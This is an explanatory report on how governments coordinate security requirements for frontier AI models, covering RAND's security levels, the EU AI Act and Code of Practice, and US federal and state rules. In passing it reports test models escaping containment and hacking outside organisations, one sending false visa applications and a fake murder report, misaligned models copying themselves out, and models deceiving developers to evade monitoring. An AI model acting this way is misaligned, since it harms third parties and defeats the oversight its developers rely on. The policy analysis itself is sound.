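# Regulatory cooperation between countries on frontier AI security requirements

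## What frontier AI security means and how countries coordinate rules

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the systems around them, from theft, tampering, insiders and loss of control. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest current capability. For years, each developer decided for itself how well to protect its models. Governments have begun to impose security requirements, which are duties to protect a model or to report when protection fails. Each government writes its own requirements, but the same few companies, most of them American, serve customers in nearly every allied country. Regulatory cooperation means getting these separate rules to work together, or at least not to conflict.

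### What there is to protect

Most research on the subject starts from the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, quoted training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. They still need to know the model's architecture, but they may be able to infer it from the file.

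A developer can close a customer's account on its own servers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. The copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer cannot monitor it and the thief can duplicate it or retrain it to remove its refusals. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that a model's size affects how well takedown requests work, because large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. Such requests may therefore help against a thief who rents computers, but not against an intelligence service that owns them.

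Training methods are a separate asset from model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stealing weights gives a thief one working model immediately, whereas stealing a method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

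Methods are also harder to protect than model weights, because a person may be able to explain a training technique in a few sentences. Frontier weights are terabytes in size, so a company can slow theft by limiting the outgoing bandwidth of the servers that store them. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to transfer.

Frontier AI security also covers computing infrastructure, which includes chips, data centres, networks and the software that runs on them. An attacker can go through this infrastructure to reach the model weights, or damage it to stop the work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for chips that decrypt a model only inside the processor, so that an attacker who has compromised the host computer learns nothing. It finds that current commercial chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance,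 memory isolation still depends on the host's central processor.

Finally, developers now use AI agents internally to write code or run experiments without step-by-step supervision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with broad access can show employees material from projects they have no permission to see. An attacker might also poison training data so that a model reveals secrets in response to a trigger. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) describes a rule of thumb for limiting the damage. The danger grows when one agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside, so a company should avoid giving one agent all three abilities for higher-risk work. Restricting an agent this way makes it less useful.

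### Who the attackers are

Criminals want money, while states want the technology or want to deny it to a rival. Insiders threaten both kinds of asset because they already have access. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence gathering as the top threat to training methods. This includes bribery, planted job candidates, and employees who talk too much at conferences.

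AI is changing what each attacker can do. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents throughout their cyber operations, and that unskilled criminals have sold ransomware written with AI. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so he has close ties to the companies that sell the tools. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources.

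The model itself may also be an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat that may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat because, they argue, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model. Limits on outgoing data do help against both, but it is less clear that measures to keep outsiders out would, since the model starts with legitimate access.

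### RAND's five security levels

The common vocabulary for frontier AI security comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce these definitions, along with the rough size of operation each class can mount.

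| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they come | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
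| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

The first two levels mostly require good commercial practice, applied consistently, including prompt software updates, hardware login keys, and weights stored on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, the company must assume that the attacker is already inside, so it restricts access to the weights and requires staff to use an interface that hinders copying. SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware, including physical caps on output, because software alone can no longer be trusted. SL5 puts the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for production use, and supervises everyone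 who comes near them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

These levels have gaps as a basis for rules. The 2024 report deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a company could satisfy it and still be open to tampering, sabotage or the loss of its training methods. The experts also agreed far less about the highest levels than about the lowest. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND did not present its lists of measures as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A rule requiring "SL4" would therefore set a goal, but inspectors would still need a list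 of things to check.

Several groups have since built on the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to training methods, with 44 attack routes and a parallel set of five levels. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its safety policy, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a "Security Level 2+" standard in the April 2026 version. The most detailed use is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force includes security engineers from frontier developers. It covers tampering and availability as well as theft. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a developer could put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

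That draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and on the US intelligence community's specifications for secure rooms, which cover details such as wall construction. An ally that adopted the draft would therefore be adopting US government practice.

### Security and the safety of outputs

Security in this sense differs from the safety of a model's outputs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a distinction that most of the field would accept. Security mitigations prevent outsiders from taking or altering the weights, while deployment mitigations, such as training a model to refuse or monitoring its users, counter misuse. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have poorly protected weights, and a thief who obtains them can remove the refusals.

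Distillation falls between model theft and misuse. The attacker queries a model in bulk and trains another model on the answers, without taking any files. Meserole warns that this transfers capabilities without the safeguards. RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model, but the main evidence of it is in customer traffic, where companies also look for misuse.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the government used "security" for a wider set of risks: help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Much of that concerns what models output. When British and American officials agree to cooperate on "AI security", they may mean different risks.

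### The forms of coordination

Countries can coordinate one part of a security regime without coordinating the rest. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that each depends on four elements: a body with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Two countries may share requirements but disagree about who inspects, or accept each other's inspections even though their requirements differ. The forms of coordination below are ordered from loosest to tightest.

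The loosest form of cooperation is sharing information. Governments tell each other about threats, incidents or test results, and each draws its own conclusions. Securities regulators work this way under a 2002 memorandum, through which they share evidence about cross-border fraud.

Common guidance is advice that agencies in several countries all publish and that companies can legally ignore. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, issues core principles of supervision that likewise have no legal force of their own.

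A common technical standard is detailed enough for an engineer to build to it and an auditor to check against it. Ports around the world can handle the same shipping containers because manufacturers follow one set of dimensions. Standards are usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to them.

Equivalence and mutual recognition let countries cooperate while their rules remain different. Under equivalence, one country decides that another's rule achieves the same result and can be accepted in place of its own. The European Union made such a decision in 2016 about American supervision of clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's tests, audits or certificates. These agreements usually cover conformity assessment, the check that shows whether a company meets a requirement. For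 example, European and American regulators accept each other's inspections of medicine factories.

Countries coordinate most tightly when they adopt identical laws, as Australia and New Zealand do with their shared code for the composition and labelling of food. This is the fullest kind of harmonisation, the general term for two or more countries adopting the same requirement.

The ranking is roughly by how much freedom each government gives up. A common standard fixes the content of a rule but lets each government make the final decision on compliance. Under recognition, each government largely keeps its own rules but accepts the other's compliance decisions. A tighter form of cooperation does not guarantee better security, since two countries can enact the same weak law.

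A country can also copy a partner's rules without any agreement. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has for decades aligned much of its product law with EU rules it has no vote on. Copying is quick and saves companies from having to meet a second set of requirements. But the partner doesn't have to consult the copying country before changing the rules or share what its inspectors find.

### Who has authority over the developers

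These forms of cooperation depend on each partner having something to trade, and bargaining power in frontier AI is very uneven. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares developers' published safety policies, lists twelve companies, nine of which have an American headquarters or parent company. The other three are Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Britain has somewhat more leverage than other allies because Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California.

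The small number of frontier AI companies is an advantage because international governance could concentrate on just five to ten of them, as Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposed an international agency to harmonise and monitor national regimes, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. His argument assumed that progress would keep depending on ever more computing power. This reward builds on export controls, so it depends heavily on the US government.

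The United States can enter an American developer's data centre, question its staff and prosecute its managers. An ally must mostly rely on extraterritorial reach, the application of its law to companies based elsewhere, usually by making compliance a condition of selling in its market. This can work well for the safety of outputs, because a regulator in Paris or Tokyo can test a model over the internet. It works less well for security, because the evidence is in data centres and personnel files in the United States, and an ally's inspectors need the company's consent or the US government's help to see it.

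The ultimate penalty, barring a model from the market, is also awkward. If an ally bars a model because its developer guards the weights badly, the ally's own businesses lose access to it, but the weights are no safer and a thief could still use them against that country. The imbalance grows at the highest security levels, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government involvement, which for an American company means primarily the American government.

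Allies have reason to care whether every developer is secure, not just the best one. Google DeepMind says that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless all the relevant companies adopt them. Securing one model does little to protect the public if a thief can steal an equally capable one from another company.

Close partners discuss frontier AI security mainly in three groups. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members are used to sharing secrets, and their cyber agencies often publish joint advice. The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the EU also takes part. It issues political declarations that are not legally binding. The EU is the only one of the three that can make law, and its regulations apply directly to companies in all 27 member states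 and to foreign companies that sell there. The United States, where most frontier AI developers are based, is not a member of the EU. South Korea, which has its own AI law and aims to develop frontier AI, belongs to none of the three groups.

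## The European Union's security obligations

The European Union's security requirement is part of the AI Act, a regulation the EU adopted in 2024. The requirement is about one line long, and most of the detail comes from a voluntary code. The EU has been able to punish breaches of the requirement only since August 2026.

### Which models carry the duty

The Act places its heaviest duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion) to train it.

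The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computing power used.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the training data, benchmark results and number of users. This power is likely to matter more over time, because if training methods keep improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, developers will reach today's capabilities with far fewer operations.

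### What Article 55 requires

Under Article 55, developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*.

The Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, a non-binding explanatory passage, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. A developer could not tell from the Act alone whether its security had to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

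### The security goal

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, and only the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is specific to systemic-risk models. That chapter asks each developer to begin by setting a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its protections should stop.

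The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given the current and future capabilities of its models. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the staff, and AI models that act against the company.

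This outside attacker is nearly identical to the one in RAND's SL3. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would have committed developers to at least SL3 or an equivalent, with SL4 and SL5 as higher goals. Samwald and colleagues dropped the levels from the final text and mentioned RAND's report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with.

The minimum therefore changed less than the wording suggests. The main loss is the explicit step up to defending against state attackers, who are now covered only as "other expected threat actors". Given the state-linked operations that Meserole described, a frontier developer could hardly claim not to expect such attackers, but it still decides how strong a state operation to plan for.

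RAND did not write its report as a compliance regime, which was a reason to drop its security levels. The Code instead lists items for inspectors to check, most of them at about the SL3 standard.

### Measures for weights, interfaces and insiders

An appendix to the chapter pairs each security objective with at least one measure. The general measures are good commercial practice, such as multi-factor login, email filters and prompt software updates. The more demanding ones protect unreleased weights. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to:

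- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- set up alerts for any copying to a device the company does not manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip;
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep them afterwards;
- limit access to data centres to the staff who need it, and inspect the sites regularly.

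Developers must also use confidential computing, which processes the weights inside a protected part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. This requirement applies only "as appropriate", so developers have flexibility where the hardware is not ready.

Interfaces are the software through which people and programs use the weights. The developer must explicitly authorise each person and program, and review those permissions at least every six months. It must also check the interface code for vulnerabilities and make the weights harder to copy, for instance by limiting the rate of output. Only a small number of people should have access that bypasses these protections.

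To guard against insider threats, the Code calls for background checks on anyone who has or might obtain access to the weights or to the systems that control access to them. Developers must also check training data for signs of tampering and train staff to recognise insider threats. They must run the model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, to stop it from copying itself elsewhere.

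Training methods are less protected than model weights. The specific measures above mostly cover weights, so the general network defences are the main protection for a developer's research insights.

### Outside checks and alternative measures

The chapter is less strict about outside checks of security. Developers must attack their own defences frequently, pay outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, and keep a team that responds to alerts. But they need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate". By contrast, they must normally bring in independent evaluators to test a model's capabilities. Outsiders may therefore test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without anyone outside the company checking whether the model could be stolen.

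A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This resembles equivalence, but applied to a company's measures instead of another country's law. An American developer that has built its defences on US government controls can argue that these defences meet the EU's objectives, to avoid building a second set. Samwald and colleagues also recognise that developers may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground.

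The AI Office must receive this report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version. The developer may redact only what the national security laws that apply to it require. This exception could become important at higher security levels, because if the US government helps a company defend itself against foreign intelligence services, American secrecy law may prevent the company from describing those defences to the AI Office.

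### Openly released weights

The security measures apply until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A company that plans an open release must therefore protect the model from theft only until release day, when anyone can download the weights.

The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. When a developer anywhere releases a strong open model, every signatory can drop these measures for its weaker closed models. The Code does not specify how to compare two models, which is a problem if one is better at programming and the other at biology.

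The exemption makes more sense for theft than for tampering, because an attacker who alters a closed model can harm a company or hospital that relies on it, even if a stronger model is available for download. Developers of exempt models still have the duty in Article 55, but the Code gives them no list of measures to follow.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm.

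| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

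The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. While the incident is unresolved, the developer updates its report at least every four weeks. It submits a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Samwald and colleagues add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a developer to withhold it.

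The five-day deadline has a weak legal basis. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the other three rows of the table but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code adds that category, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. If a company's weights had been stolen but no harm was visible yet, the company could argue that it owed a report under the Code but not under the law.

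### Who signed the Code

The Code is not legally binding, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Developers can use the Code to show compliance until European standards written by the EU's standards bodies come into effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

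A developer that does not sign the EU code of practice must show compliance by other means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may still sign at any time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are all the members of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta. The European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list does not include the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Most leading American developers have therefore accepted the same security measures,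 while Meta and the Chinese companies have to meet only the general wording of Article 55.

### Foreign developers and unreleased models

The Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A developer that keeps its weights in Texas and sells access in France must protect them to the same standard as one that keeps them in Lyon. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact.

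It is less clear how the Act treats models before they are put on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion matters for security because a thief may want a model just as much before its release as after. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

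*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines four readings of Article 2 that would bring internally used models within the Act. On one reading, the Act could apply when a foreign developer makes an internal system's output available to its staff in Europe. Article 55 also gives some support to a wide reading, because it refers to risks that arise from a model's development.

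In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Four members of the European Parliament complained that the EU's rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this, saying that the Commission could enforce the AI Act from the testing phase onward if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market.

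A Commission official gave a slightly narrower account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they would take effect once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Some legal experts cited by the outlet said that the Act covers only models already on the market. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones might not be.

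The Commission's reading fits escapes better than thefts. An escaped agent that hacks a European company has an obvious effect on the EU market. If a spy copies an unreleased model from an American server, the theft has no effect in Europe until someone uses the copy, possibly months later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines.

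An investigation usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

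The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, including how they guard against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, so most of the early enforcement was not about security.

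In October, the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. It followed up with more specific questions in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

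Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained the follow-up to ECO in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously limits the reporting duty, because the deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the Commission gets the least warning about the companies that monitor their models worst.

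OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test the Act's research exemption. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined either company.

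### Objections to the Code and its enforcement

Meta and the US administration object that the EU demands too much. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Bertuzzi reported that the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary and that companies may comply in other ways. The Code's five-day deadline for breaches has no counterpart in the Act, which supports Kaplan's claim about the text. But a company that refuses the Code still has to persuade the AI Office that its security is adequate, without an agreed list to work from.

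Other critics think the EU checks too little. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, pointed out in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims and to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argued that the AI Office's staff of about 125 is far too small. Regnier replied that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced companies to hand over information, but he gave The New Indian Express no details.

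The Commission has begun to build secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, which would reduce its dependence on developers. That dependence was clear in May 2026, when OpenAI had offered it access to a new cyber model but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

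The test environments will be of little use for checking how developers protect their weights. Article 92 of the Act provides for access to the model through interfaces and other technical means, including its source code, but it does not mention visits to the data centres that store the weights. The AI Office will mostly have to rely on documents from the company and on outside reviewers the company has hired to check an American developer's register of copies or its background checks.

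## Federal and state requirements in the United States

The United States has no federal statute that requires frontier developers to protect their models. Since June 2026 it has had an executive order, a voluntary accord and a White House demand for incident reports. The binding duties come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress is debating whether to replace these laws or build on them.

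### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. His administration had consistently resisted proposals that might slow AI companies. According to Mondaq, the administration changed course after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared, models that can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

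The order introduced the category of covered frontier model, which is defined by a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and has no computing threshold like the EU's. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA, NIST and White House officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for this ability. The Director of the NSA makes the final decision on which models qualify. The Director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and defence officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

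A capability test can identify a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. But because the benchmarks are classified, neither developers nor allied governments can determine on their own whether a model qualifies. A developer can ask the US government during the model's development.

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that the government helps choose and that receive the model early to strengthen their defences. This early release may come well before the public one. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days of government access.

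The order promises participating developers safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It left the details to the agencies, including how they would protect model weights and trade secrets. These safeguards apply to what the government receives. The review sets no standard for how well developers must protect weights on their own servers, so a company could cooperate fully and still have weights that are easy to steal.

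The order also provides that nothing in its review section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

### How voluntary the review is

The government has stopped or delayed releases anyway. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the first eight weeks as an informal process without published criteria or fixed timelines. In that period, the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days through an export control order, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. By August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified grounds.

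A former White House staffer argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this amounted to involuntary licensing, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. However, the review itself gives the administration no way to compel a company. The administration had to use a different legal power, export control, to force Anthropic's shutdown. A developer that refuses review still risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

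The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for the review. The White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Semafor's columnist defended some of this secrecy because the review also gives the US government early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities. De Mooy answers that the government could publish the threshold and classify only the tests. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades. Companies knew which key lengths triggered the rules, but not how the government assessed a product. Allies could also copy a published threshold.

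### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

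Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the accord includes Meta but not Amazon or Microsoft. An ally that relied on the accord would therefore miss two members of the Frontier Model Forum. The commitment to an outside auditor is the most useful one for security, if the auditor examines how a company protects its model weights and governments can see the findings.

### The demand for incident reports

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October it announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models and repair the harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step.

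The announcement followed several incidents at Anthropic. The company had told the State Department that a test model submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one in May. One of its models had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The State Department processed none of the applications, and its systems were not breached. Anthropic found the incidents only in late September, so even an immediate report would have come weeks or months after they happened.

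The demand applies to every company that develops AI, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Companies must report incidents immediately, help the organisations affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The task force warned that it would not tolerate late reports. But the press accounts of the statement do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a company must report a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone.

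Those accounts also do not cite a statute or specify a penalty. The task force's power is advisory. Its charter requires it to review how companies report breaches and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. On 17 October, eight days after the announcement, Clayton said that establishing a reporting process was a central priority, and MeriTalk described the task force as still considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, or by early February 2027.

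For now, the demand is best understood as political pressure backed by the president. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill before each release has good reason to comply. But a foreign regulator cannot treat the demand as a legal duty, because a company that stayed silent would not have broken any identified rule.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

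A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover, among other topics, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

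The clause covers theft and tampering. But the law only requires the developer to describe its practices and follow them. It sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it. The developer may also redact the published version to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security. Some redaction is sensible because a full account of the defences would help an attacker, but it leaves outside readers unable to judge how well the weights are protected.

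SB 53 also requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
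- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The first item's wording severely limits its use for security. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, this item does not require the developer to report the theft. The Anthropic incidents also show how narrow the third item is, because false visa applications injure no one.

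SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. By default, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. California therefore has a clear right to information that the EU may be able to demand only under a contested reading of the AI Act.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or follow its framework, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or fails to report an incident. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU.

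### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the final version uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

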